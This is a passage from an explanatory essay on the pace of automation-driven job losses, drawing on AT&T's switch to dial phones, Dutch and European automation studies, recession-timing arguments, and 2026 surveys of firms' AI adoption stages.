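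Yet the estimated change in young women's employment rate was close to zero. The margin of error was wide, and Feigenbaum and Gross could only just rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. More young women became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or worked in restaurants, which paid less. The youngest were more likely to work in restaurants. Where the Great Depression began most severely, young women's employment did fall after cutovers.

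The sudden loss of jobs did lasting damage to some of the women who held them, but the next generation mostly found other work, perhaps partly because other employers were creating jobs that suited the same people. Much of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

### Sixty years to convert the network

The national figures look very different from those for a single city.

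| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T telephones with dial service | Very few | 32% | 60% |
| Operators in the telephone industry | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Young, white, American-born women among them | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |

During the 1920s, almost a third of AT&T's telephones switched to dial, yet the number of operators rose by 47,000 because the network was growing quickly. The national total therefore hid the jobs lost to automation. In the 1930s the total fell by 16%, but the number of young women working as operators fell by about 60%, partly because the remaining work went to older operators.

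An inventor built the first automatic telephone switching system in 1889. In 1917, AT&T began recommending that its local companies use the technology in large cities. It installed its first dial telephones in 1919 but did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross give two main reasons for the delay.

Almost everything else at AT&T depended on the telephone operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped customers who were having trouble. Customers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T added letters to the numbers on the dial.

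Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why this discourages piecemeal automation. A company has several activities, each of which combines a task of its own with one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity by α/2. Using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, lowers it by a further β. Leaving aside the price of the machines, each activity costs

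- 1 − β if people do everything
- 1 − α/2 if the company automates only the shared task
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Whenever β is greater than α/2, automating only the shared task makes the company worse off, even if the machine is free, so the company has to choose between changing everything and changing nothing. Fixed adjustment costs give firms a reason to delay changes and make several at once, but here a partial change loses money even if making it costs nothing.

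The other reason is that small exchanges had much less to gain. A network of n customers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 customers and 50 million for 10,000, so manual service became very complicated in big cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

AT&T automated while it was expanding, mainly to slow the rise in its costs, so it does not fit the idea that firms automate when they turn from growth to saving money. The Depression slowed the installation of dial equipment, whereas in Koenders and Rogerson's model weak demand is the best time to reorganize. A slump may free up managers' time, but machines also require money and confidence that customers will return.

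AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so few competitors could take its customers if it waited to automate. This may have lengthened the delay, although manual exchanges lasted into the 1970s in Britain and until 1991 in Australia, where the state ran the telephone service.

### Dutch firms that spent heavily on automation

Telephone switching is an unusually simple case because one machine replaced one occupation on a known date. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) studied a much wider range of technologies in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, using Dutch records from 2000 to 2016. The records covered 35,567 firms in all private industries except finance. The firms reported how much they paid outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service.

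The researchers looked for spikes in this spending. A firm had a spike in a given year if

automation spending that year ÷ average total costs ≥ 3 × the average of this ratio in the firm's other years

If Calder's automation spending normally equaled 0.3% of its other costs, a year in which it reached 0.9% or more would count as a spike. About 29% of the firms had at least one spike, and four in five of those had exactly one. Bessen and colleagues suggest that firms spend in bursts because custom software and staff training are hard to resell or undo, and because reorganizing production has a fixed cost.

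The definition includes only firms that automate in bursts. A firm that spends heavily but steadily never has a spike, so the results may not apply to it.

Employment at firms with spikes was already growing about two percentage points a year faster than at firms without them, so comparing the two could make automation look good for jobs even if it was not. Bessen and colleagues therefore compared workers at firms that had a spike to workers at firms whose spike came at least five years later. All the workers had been with their employer for at least three years, and the two groups had similar earlier pay and worked in the same industries.

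More workers left after a spike, but the difference took years to build up. In the fifth year, counting the spike year as the first, 12.5% of the remaining workers left, compared with 8.8% in the other group. Earnings losses also grew, from about 1% of a year's pay in the first year to 3% in the fifth. They totaled 10% of a year's pay, or about €4,000 per worker. This average includes the many people who stayed, so those who lost their jobs must have lost far more.

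In the published version of the study (2025), the total earnings loss is 9%, with larger losses among older workers, workers with a middle level of education and workers in smaller firms. In the 2020 version, the losses came from days out of work, while daily pay for people with jobs changed little. Benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings, and some workers retired early.

Research on mass layoffs, by contrast, typically counts only firms that lose at least 30% of their workforce at once. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier draft by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, concludes that automation displaces far fewer people than mass layoffs, and more gradually. In the 2020 version, the researchers give possible explanations: permanent contracts make it expensive to dismiss people, new systems take time to work properly, and firms and workers may need time to find out whether they still suit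 each other.

Individual firms may still have cut staff in steps, since cuts made in different years look gradual when averaged over many firms. The Dutch results are good evidence that a burst of spending does not usually lead to a large round of layoffs immediately. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside each firm later, and they do not separate dismissals from resignations.

Firms may also have hired fewer people. In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), the same researchers found that employment growth slowed markedly around a spike, both in manufacturing and in other sectors.

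### Robots in France, Denmark and Germany

The apparent effect of robots on a firm depends on the comparison used. Bessen and colleagues note that firms that adopt automation generally grow faster than firms that do not. But Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that employment fell at French firms that adopted robots when they tracked the firms through adoption or otherwise tried to isolate the robots' effect. As with the Dutch firms, successful companies may simply be more likely to automate.

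Bessen and colleagues report that the economist Anders Humlum also found distinct episodes of automation in Denmark. Feigenbaum and Gross cite his work among studies in which automation can increase an adopting firm's demand for labor, either because the firm sells more or because it needs more people for other work. They also see a similarity with the telephone operators, since in both cases the workers with the least time to adjust lost the most. A burst of investment can therefore harm particular workers without reducing the firm's total staff.

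In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that the burden of adjusting to robots fell on young people entering the labor market, as Raymond and Dillon (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. This differs from the Dutch case, where existing workers lost their jobs. The German study compared regions with different exposure to robots, so it is better evidence about who lost out than about how quickly individual firms changed. But if most of the loss comes through reduced hiring, a factory's workforce can take years to shrink even when the factory installs its robots quickly.

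Mid-career workers sometimes lose more than young ones. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) estimated how robots affected the lifetime earnings that US workers could expect from their occupation and area. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered those expected earnings by about 1.5%, or $3,360. The largest losses were among people with 6 to 20 years of experience, who may have built up skills for a career that no longer led where they expected. People with less experience could change direction more easily. This study also compared areas, so it includes people whose employer never bought a robot.

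Across these cases, investment was more concentrated in time than job loss. Dutch and Danish firms automated in distinct episodes, but the Dutch workers left over several years, and in Germany the burden fell largely on people looking for their first job. The telephone exchanges were the only case where jobs clearly disappeared as the new equipment arrived. They were unusual because the machine both did almost all of the local work immediately and left the old switchboards useless.

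### Installed equipment and subscriptions

Companies usually buy generative AI as a subscription, which they can cancel or extend to a few more employees. This removes one reason for lumpy investment, because a firm that can cancel next year risks less by starting now. It can also keep its existing way of working while it tries the software. A telephone exchange could not send one call in ten through a new machine without changing its customers' telephones, but Calder could let AI handle one order in ten and leave the rest to its clerks. As AI's share of orders rose, Calder could replace fewer of the clerks who left, instead of keeping a full staff until a changeover date.

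However, the subscription may be only a small part of the cost. For AI to take over most of Calder's orders, the company also has to rebuild its order desk. That is more like the projects in the Dutch data, which included automated customer service, than like buying software licenses. The changes may also depend on one another, as dialing depended on directories and telephone numbers.

The published Dutch study supports this distinction. It found that workers lost earnings when their firms invested in automation, but not when their firms invested in computers. A chatbot that staff use freely during the experimentation phase may be closer to a computer, which people use for many kinds of work. An AI system that processes orders from start to finish is closer to a self-service checkout. A firm could buy both from the same supplier, so the purchase alone is a poor guide to what will happen to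 its jobs.

Early evidence from programming looks more like the German pattern than the telephone exchanges. Raymond and Dillon studied large firms that bought GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and found that these firms hired fewer technical workers in the first year without increasing separations. Although Copilot is a subscription, its adoption had a discrete start, because firms often adopted it when they reviewed an existing software contract and then bought licenses for most of their technical staff. But a tool that suggests code leaves most of a programmer's job in place, so its first year of use is limited evidence about systems that can do the whole job.

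AI could be more disruptive than installed equipment for two further reasons. A telephone switch did much the same work for years after installation, whereas a software supplier can improve its product overnight, so more jobs can keep becoming unnecessary long after the purchase. This can also happen without a new spike in spending as a warning.

The other difference is that equipment takes time to build and install. AT&T could not convert every city at once, and even similar cities sometimes converted years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, waited until 1939. Thousands of firms can get a better AI model on the same day, including small ones that could never have afforded a machine of their own. They would still need time to reorganize, but the rollout of the technology would stagger their job cuts much less.

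## Earlier job losses over the business cycle

A recession hits most employers at about the same time, so it could lead many of them to cut staff together. Some economists argue that this has already happened several times. They say technology advanced year after year, but employers cut the jobs it had made unnecessary mainly during recessions. If AI follows the same pattern, it could spread during a long period of growth with little visible effect on employment, then put many people out of work within a year or two.

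### Routine jobs and jobless recoveries

The best-known evidence comes from *The Trend is the Cycle* (2014), by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu. The paper divides US occupations into four groups, by whether the work is routine or non-routine and whether it is cognitive (mainly mental) or manual. People can do routine work by following well-defined instructions, while non-routine work takes flexibility, problem-solving or dealing with other people.

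| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Sales and office work | Managers, engineers, designers, lawyers |
| Manual | Production, construction, maintenance, transport | Food preparation, personal care, health care support |

Routine jobs are the ones computers and industrial machines could most easily take over. Jaimovich and Siu found that nearly 90% of the fall in routine employment since the mid-1980s came within twelve months of a recession. The recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, plus the year after each, made up only about a fifth of that period.

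The same three recessions had jobless recoveries. In the two years after a recession's low point, US employment grew by a little over 5% before 1990 but has grown by just under 1% since, according to Graetz and Michaels (2017) in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* Jaimovich and Siu link these weak recoveries to routine jobs, which came back after earlier recessions but did not return after the later ones. They calculated that if routine jobs had recovered as they used to, total employment would have recovered too.

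### How steady automation can produce uneven losses

This timing does not prove that firms postponed their cuts. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 jobs, and technology removes 1,000 of them every year. Changes in demand also add 1,000 jobs a year during eight years of growth and remove 4,000 a year during a two-year recession.

| Change in jobs | Eight years of growth | Two years of recession | Whole decade |
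|---|---|---|---|
| From technology | −8,000 | −2,000 | −10,000 |
| From demand | +8,000 | −8,000 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

In this example, no firm ever keeps a job it doesn't need. Employment falls only during the recession and doesn't recover afterward. Yet four-fifths of the reduction in the need for workers due to technology happens during the years of growth, when rising demand hides it.

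The distinction matters for forecasts about AI. If firms save up their cuts, a longer boom leaves them with more surplus jobs and leads to a bigger fall in employment, as in the models of postponed reorganization. If automation is steady, no such surplus builds up, and a recession removes only the jobs lost to weak demand and to a year or two of ordinary automation. An economist with only employment totals would struggle to tell the two apart. Doing so also takes evidence of whether the recession changed how employers work.

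### Job advertisements after the Great Recession

In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2016), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used online job advertisements from before and after the Great Recession of 2007–2009 to compare US metropolitan areas that it hit hard with areas that it hit less. They ranked the areas using the mix of industries each had before the recession, so that purely local problems would not distort the comparison.

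Employers in areas hit harder by the recession raised the requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere did, for example by asking for more education and experience. Employers everywhere could buy much the same computers and software, so if automation were steady, advertisements should have changed at a similar pace in both kinds of area. The difference lasted until at least the end of 2015, six years after the recession ended. It was largest in routine office jobs, and the areas and firms that raised their requirements most also tended to invest more in equipment.

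Hershbein and Kahn found that the difference persisted, which suggests that employers were not simply asking for more because many people were out of work. If they had been, their demands should have fallen again once workers became scarce. Blair and Deming found similar evidence in national figures. In *Structural Increases in Skill Demand After the Great Recession*, they report that the share of vacancies requiring a bachelor's degree rose by more than 60% between 2007 and 2019, a period when workers were becoming harder to find.

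That long rise in requirements also fits poorly with the recession explanation, because employers kept raising them in good years. The two results are compatible if a recession speeds up a change that would have come anyway. Hershbein and Kahn therefore provide good evidence that a recession sped up reorganization. However, job advertisements describe the worker a firm wants to hire, not what happened to the previous one, so their data cannot show how many jobs firms cut in the process.

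### The argument applied to AI

The labor economist Gad Levanon argued in his newsletter Labor Matters that job losses from technology, including AI, are often less gradual than the technology's progress (*Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don't*, 2026). US manufacturing lost roughly 7 million jobs between 1979 and 2010. Most of those losses came during the recessions of 1981–82, 2001 and 2008–09 or in the year or two after each, and manufacturing employment was much more stable in between. Office and administrative support lost more than 2 million jobs during and after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and has never returned to its 2000 peak.

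Levanon points out that robots, software and offshoring were available throughout, but recessions gave managers "the urgency, the cover, and the permission" to make cuts that were already possible. In good times, layoffs damage morale and reputation, firms lose know-how, and none wants to be the first to announce cuts. He thinks AI is already displacing some workers, but expects the more painful and visible losses during and after the next recession.

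Levanon's argument about cover adds the effect of other firms' layoffs to the models of adjustment costs. If a firm attracts less blame when others are also cutting jobs, each round of layoffs makes it easier for the next firm to cut, which would bring the cuts closer together. But the reluctance to go first has limits, since Amazon and UPS announced large cuts in 2025, when there was no recession to blame.

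Gita Gopinath, then the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made a similar argument two years before Levanon. In a speech published as the IMF's *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), she described firms that invest their profits in automation in good years while keeping workers who add less and less value, then let those workers go in a downturn. She estimated that AI could replace 30% of jobs in advanced economies, including skilled office jobs, so the next recession would put more people at risk than earlier ones. Many of those who lost their jobs might be unable to repay their debts, which would spread the damage to banks.

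Gopinath supported this with Jaimovich and Siu's figure, but she presented it as a share of "automation related" losses. Jaimovich and Siu had counted all net losses in routine occupations, whatever the cause, so the figure cannot show that automation caused them. She also stressed that she was describing a risk, not making a prediction. Confino (2024), in *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption*, reported that by November 2024 Gopinath was warning policymakers that a recession could bring an "abrupt shift" even if they saw no effect yet.

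In August 2025, JPMorgan economist Murat Tasci extended the argument to non-routine cognitive workers, such as scientists, engineers and lawyers. In past recessions their employment barely dipped below its earlier peak, and they usually led the recovery. Ma (2025) reports in *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* that Tasci thinks AI could change this. These workers now hold nearly 45% of US jobs, up from 30% in the early 1980s, so a slow recovery among them would harm the economy much more than it once would have.

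Tasci, quoted in Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge of millions*, gives the same reason for the timing as Koenders and Rogerson, that reorganizing costs a firm less in a recession.

Tasci also found that, for the first time, non-routine cognitive workers made up a larger share of the unemployed than non-routine manual workers did, a sign he called "ominous." Some of this is because non-routine cognitive workers have become a larger share of all workers. When a group grows from 30% to 45% of all workers, its share of the unemployed also grows by half if the ratio of its unemployment rate to the average rate stays the same. The group's own unemployment rate would be a better guide.

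According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers whose work AI could affect most, and by 0.85 points among those whose work it could affect least. This is evidence against large job losses from AI by 2026, but not against Tasci's forecast, because he expects the losses to come in a recession.

### Recoveries in 17 countries

Computers and robots spread through other rich countries, and middle-skill jobs declined there too. If technology caused the jobless recoveries in the United States, those countries should also have had them. Graetz and Michaels tested this with data on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011.

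One study of 17 countries measured how far growth fell below its normal rate in a recession year and in each of the next two years, and tested whether the shortfall became larger after 1985, when information technology was spreading quickly. In the first year of recovery, the shortfall in economic growth increased by about 1.1 percentage points. The shortfall in hours worked increased by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Output recovered more slowly than it used to, but recoveries did not become more jobless.

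Graetz and Michaels also ranked 28 industries by how routine their work was, with finance, retail and parts of manufacturing near the top. In the United States after 1985, an industry one standard deviation more routine than average lost a further 2 percentage points of growth in hours in the first year of recovery, compared with its earlier pattern. Across all 17 countries, the equivalent figure was about 0.3 points, again indistinguishable from zero. If technology was the cause, recoveries should have slowed most in the countries where routine industries declined most over the long run, but they did not.

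This is strong evidence against a general rule that automation produces jobless recoveries, but weaker evidence about the recessions themselves. Graetz and Michaels found some signs that recessions after 1985 became worse for middle-skill workers, though recoveries did not. Industries that relied heavily on information technology also had somewhat slower job growth in the first year of recovery, but not in the second. Outside the United States, routine industries did not grow more slowly over the long run after 1985. Comparing industries may therefore miss routine jobs that disappeared within industries whose total employment held up, although the separate figures for middle-skill workers partly make up for this.

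The United States may differ because its firms use technology differently or because of its policies. Graetz and Michaels mention research on extended unemployment benefits and Berger's argument about weaker unions, but they do not settle which explanation is right. If the difference comes from how easily firms can lay people off, AI could cause abrupt cuts in an American recession and a slow decline in countries where dismissal is expensive.

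### Imports and weak demand

Much of Levanon's evidence comes from manufacturing, where trade changed as well as technology. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the year of a US recession, and its exports then grew by about 30% a year until 2006. According to Fortune (2026), China accounted for 59.3% of US manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019. Economists call this the "China shock".

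Axios reports that manufacturing employment fell 26% between 2000 and 2019, and attributes a significant part of the fall to automation. If the estimate for China is right, automation and all other causes together explain only about 11 of those 26 percentage points. The causes cannot be separated exactly, because import competition also pushes firms to automate.

Levanon's point about timing still partly holds, since he lists globalization among the pressures that were present all along. Imports also cannot easily explain the loss of office jobs, and the cuts of 1981–82 came long before China's export boom. But a factory that closes because customers prefer cheaper imports is more like Calder losing its customers to Pell, and is a poor precedent for a firm that needs fewer people to produce the same output.

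The losses of 1981–82 also complicate the forecast, because manufacturing shed many jobs but total employment grew quickly in the recovery. A recession can therefore eliminate jobs in one sector without leading to a jobless recovery, if other employers are hiring.

Weak demand is a simpler explanation for slow recoveries. Firms with few orders have no reason to hire, whatever technology they own. This fits the 17-country results fairly well, because output also recovered more slowly there, but it does not fully explain the US results. In a summary of their research, Graetz and Michaels note that job growth in recent US recoveries was weaker than expected from output growth alone.

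The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that new jobs elsewhere can more than make up for those that technology removes, as long as total spending in the economy holds up. On this view, governments could limit the damage from AI in a recession with the usual tools, such as lower interest rates and public spending. Tasci is less confident and warns that these policies would have to deal with a new source of unemployment that affects a large share of workers. Both could be right, since more spending helps a dismissed lawyer only if it leads to a job the lawyer can do.

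### Slow shifts in occupations

Over a century, changes in what Americans do for a living look gradual. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) used census data to track each occupation's share of employment since 1880. Farming's share fell from more than 40% in 1880 to about 3% in 1970, a loss of about 4 percentage points a decade. The blue-collar share stayed near 40% until 1960, then fell to 20% by 2010.

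Churn measures how much the mix of occupations changes over a decade. It is the sum of the changes in each occupation group's share of employment, counting both rises and falls as positive. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment and business occupations grew from 4.4% to 5.8%, which together add 1.7 + 1.4 = 3.1 percentage points to churn. By this measure, 1940 to 1970 was the most turbulent period and 1990 to 2017 the calmest.

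Churn compares the start of a decade with its end, so it is the same whether jobs disappeared evenly or all in one year. It therefore cannot refute the claim that losses come in recessions. But the period with the least churn on record contains all three of the jobless recoveries that Jaimovich and Siu studied, so job losses can be badly timed for the people affected even when the overall shift between occupations is small.

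The recent trend in retail sales jobs is harder to reconcile with the recession pattern. Although sales is a routine occupation, retail sales held steady at around 7.5% of US employment from 2003 to 2013, through the Great Recession. The share then fell to 5.7% by 2023, with 850,000 fewer jobs, even though the economy grew for most of that decade. Deming and colleagues link the decline to online retailers, which used an earlier generation of AI to recommend products and manage stock.

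Office and administrative support followed a similar course. Its share of employment fell by 12% in the decade to 2012, which included the Great Recession, and by 22% in the decade to 2022. The number of office jobs also fell in the second decade. Otherwise, total employment would have had to grow by 28% to reduce the share that much, and it grew by far less. Employers evidently did not need a long recession to cut these jobs. The brief recession of 2020 may account for some of the losses in both occupations, but the decline in retail sales employment had begun well before it.

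### A recession with capable AI

The last US recession was in early 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The job market has been weak at times since then. In November 2025, unemployment was 4.6% and total employment had barely changed since April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025). But the economy was growing in late 2026, so firms with capable AI have not yet gone through an ordinary recession.

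Nobody knows how many surplus jobs firms would have when such a recession began. If most firms are still in the experimentation phase, they may have few jobs they could cut immediately without harming output. Redesigning work takes time, as it did at AT&T, so a recession might prompt reorganizations that finish only during the recovery. The job losses would then appear mostly as positions that firms never refill.

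Firms might also spend less on AI in a slump. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of information technology rises and falls with the economy, and that this did not change after 1985. Their finding counts against the idea that a recession sets off a burst of automation. It counts less against Gopinath's account, in which firms buy the technology in good years and wait until bad ones to cut staff. AI subscriptions may also be cheap enough, compared with salaries, for firms to keep them when they cancel other projects.

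Non-routine office jobs held up well in earlier recessions because computers could not do most of the work. The forecast that these workers will now lose jobs as routine workers did is based on what AI can do and on an analogy with other occupations, since their own history suggests the opposite.

Researchers could settle part of the dispute in the next recession by comparing firms that used AI heavily with similar firms that did not, where sales fell by the same amount at both. If the heavy users had been keeping surplus staff, their output per worker should have grown little faster than at the other firms during the boom, then jumped as they cut more people and rehired fewer. If they had been automating steadily, their output per worker should have grown faster throughout the boom, and the recession should do little to widen the gap.

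## Surveys of AI use by adoption stage and firm age

How many jobs a firm could cut in the next recession depends on how far it has adopted AI. In 2026, survey estimates of the share of firms using AI at all ranged from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten, which makes it hard to tell how many firms were at each stage of adoption.

### Why adoption rates differ

The lowest figure comes from the US government's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The news site TechInformed, summarizing a government working paper, reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

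Executives report much wider use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 78% of firms used AI in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The US responses came from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey.

The highest figure comes from an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), compares that survey with the Census survey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending.

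| Source | Whose use it measures | What counts as using AI | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20%, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US firms, according to senior executives | Use of any technology on a list that includes robotics | 78%, November 2025 |
| Ramp's records, in Benaich | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
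| McKinsey's survey, in Benaich | Organizations in 97 countries, according to people who work there | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 |

Part of the gap comes from weighting. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, whereas the Atlanta Fed's weights each firm by its number of employees, as SIEPR points out. If nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth has 910, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers are employed by a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a special set of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. Weighting by employment raised the share of firms using AI from 18% to 32%, and the weighted figure is more useful for questions about jobs.

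Question wording explains some of the large gap that remains between 32% and 78%. The executives could tick machine learning for data processing, image processing or robots as well as chatbots. The Census question covers AI use in the firm's business functions, which can miss what individuals do on their own. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some firms in the experimentation phase therefore count as non-users.

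The Census Bureau changed the wording of its AI question in November 2025. It had previously asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), and it now asks about "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. This matters because sales and marketing is the most common use, at 52% of firms with AI. Anyone comparing figures from before and after the change would mistake some of the effect of the wording for growth. Adoption was also growing rapidly under the old wording, and Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

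The surveys also reach different people. Yotzov and colleagues argue that the person who fills in the Census form is often not an executive and may not know what the firm uses. They also warn that people who take paid online surveys may not be the executives they say they are. For their own US and UK panels, they recruit executives by telephone and do not pay them to take part. The Census survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, though only around 10% replied during the months with the special questions. SIEPR cites a Federal Reserve review that found good reasons to favor the Census figures, because they come from a national sample.

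### How far the adopters have got

Most firms that use AI use little of it. The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) surveyed 313 Texas executives in May 2026 and found that two-thirds of their firms used AI. Among the 203 users, about 26% were only testing it, 52% had a small share of employees using it regularly, and 21% had many employees doing so. The Dallas Fed asked the 43 firms in the last group whether AI was part of their core business processes, and 63% said it was. Those 27 firms were roughly 13% of the AI users and 9% of all the firms surveyed.

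In the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), the share of New York service firms using AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 61% in August 2026. But only 17% of workers used AI at the median service firm that had it, and only about 5% of service firms called AI a major strategic investment.

Spending is even more uneven. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives about their budgets in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*. Average spending was expected to rise from $1,358 per employee in 2025 to $2,068 in 2026, which the researchers read as a sign that firms are moving beyond experimentation. However, more than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. For a company with Calder's 2,000 employees, that would mean a budget of at most $400,000 or at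 least $5.6 million. The smaller budget pays for licences and a pilot or two, while the larger one could pay for rebuilding the order desk.

McKinsey asks whether organizations are "scaling" AI, meaning extending it beyond pilots. In its 2025 survey, about two-thirds of respondents said their organizations had not begun to scale AI across the business, 31% said they were scaling it and 7% said they had finished, according to the trade publication IDM. In its 2026 survey, McKinsey asked about particular tools. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that 47% were scaling chatbots, but only about two in ten were scaling AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organizations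 stayed at 22%.

A firm can give every employee a chatbot without redesigning any jobs, so many firms that have done so are still in the experimentation phase. The use of agents is a better sign of change, but IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* shows that it is uneven. Even in computing departments, where scaling was most common, only 12% of respondents reported scaling agents.

### Do firms further along report more job losses?

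If the phases matter, firms that have built AI into their operations should report more staffing changes than firms running pilots. The Dallas Fed asked Texas firms how widely they used AI and whether it had changed their need for workers, but it published the answers separately, so the totals don't show whether wide users were more likely to report a change. Of the 203 firms using AI, 43 used it widely and 21 said it had reduced their need for workers. Those 21 could all be wide users, which would be about half of that group, or they could be spread evenly, at about one in ten of both wide users and other users.

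In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues used regressions, which estimate how one thing varies with another while holding other measured factors constant. Firms that used AI in more business functions, and firms that invested more in operating it, were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with job losses once the analysis accounted for those two factors.

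Firms that let staff use chatbots report little change in headcount, while firms that build AI into the business report more change, as the phase idea predicts. But the comparison covers firms at a single point in time and does not follow them from one stage to the next. A firm that had already decided to shrink might also spread AI widely to cope with having fewer people. Only 2% of firms reported a decrease in headcount. The result also does not measure pace, because a firm that lost ten people through attrition would give the same answer as one that dismissed ten in a single day.

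Other surveys cover how firms reduce staff but do not separate firms by stage. Among service firms using AI in the New York Fed's survey, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more. Reduced hiring was almost four times as common as layoffs, although layoffs were growing faster from a very low base.

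The Bank of England asked a similar question of some UK executives who expected AI to reduce their staff. They thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. The Bank asked only a sixth of the UK sample, and the answers describe plans, which could change in a bad year. Still, they are closer to the claim of gradual reduction than to a wave of dismissals.

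A Texas wholesaler told the Dallas Fed that AI would let it grow without adding staff as quickly, and that it did not see AI as a replacement for staff.

### Leaving the pilot stage

Interviews can show how a firm moves from one stage to the next, which a yearly questionnaire usually cannot. Armstrong and Shah describe how the insurer that narrowed more than 300 proposed uses to about 30 also built an in-house chatbot for its staff within weeks in 2023. Thousands of employees were soon using it after a ten-minute tutorial.

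At first, companies judged AI tools by how many people used them. When finance chiefs later asked for returns, nobody could say what the general-purpose chatbots were worth, because each employee used them differently. The companies mostly came to treat them as a running cost, like computers. This suggests that employees can use AI individually for years without anyone working out how many jobs it has made unnecessary.

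Projects that grew beyond pilots usually began with a problem the company already wanted to solve. Hospitals, for instance, expanded tools that wrote up notes from patients' visits because doctors had long complained about doing this work at home in the evening. Successful projects also tended to combine generative AI with older software. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but conventional software to send a fixed reply, since nobody could be sure what the model would write.

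Persistence helped too. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb wanted to use AI to draft parts of its drug approval applications and cut preparation time from about six months to three or four. Early attempts failed, and the company was ready to give up until it started a program in which teams improved their tools in two-week rounds.

If this is typical, firms move projects out of the pilot stage one at a time and at different speeds. In a company with 30 projects at different stages, jobs would become redundant gradually. A chief executive could still delay the cuts and make them all in one restructuring, but the technology would not require this.

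### How common is the aim of saving labor?

Schatsky (2026), in *The AI Value Levers*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, asked what companies hoped to gain from generative AI. He interviewed 30 executives about 22 uses that they believed had helped their business. The most common benefit was transferring work from people to AI (91% of uses), followed by speed (64%) and better quality (41%). A use could have several benefits. Schatsky found the executives through his professional network and asked only about successes, so the percentages describe those 22 uses and not companies in general.

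He also warns that a firm can need less labor per unit of output without spending less on labor. The accounting firm Aprio says that AI frees about 20,000 additional hours of work every four months, roughly what 30 full-time employees work in that time. Aprio intends to use the time to grow without adding people, so its staffing could stay flat while its need for labor per client falls. Gilead Sciences expects its medical writers to spend the time they save working with other teams. A firm's aim of saving labor is therefore weak evidence that it has entered the cost-optimization phase.

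Drawing on finance chiefs' responses, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that US firms' productivity gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. This need not contradict Schatsky, because a project can save labor on one task while most of the measured gain comes from a new product or extra customers.

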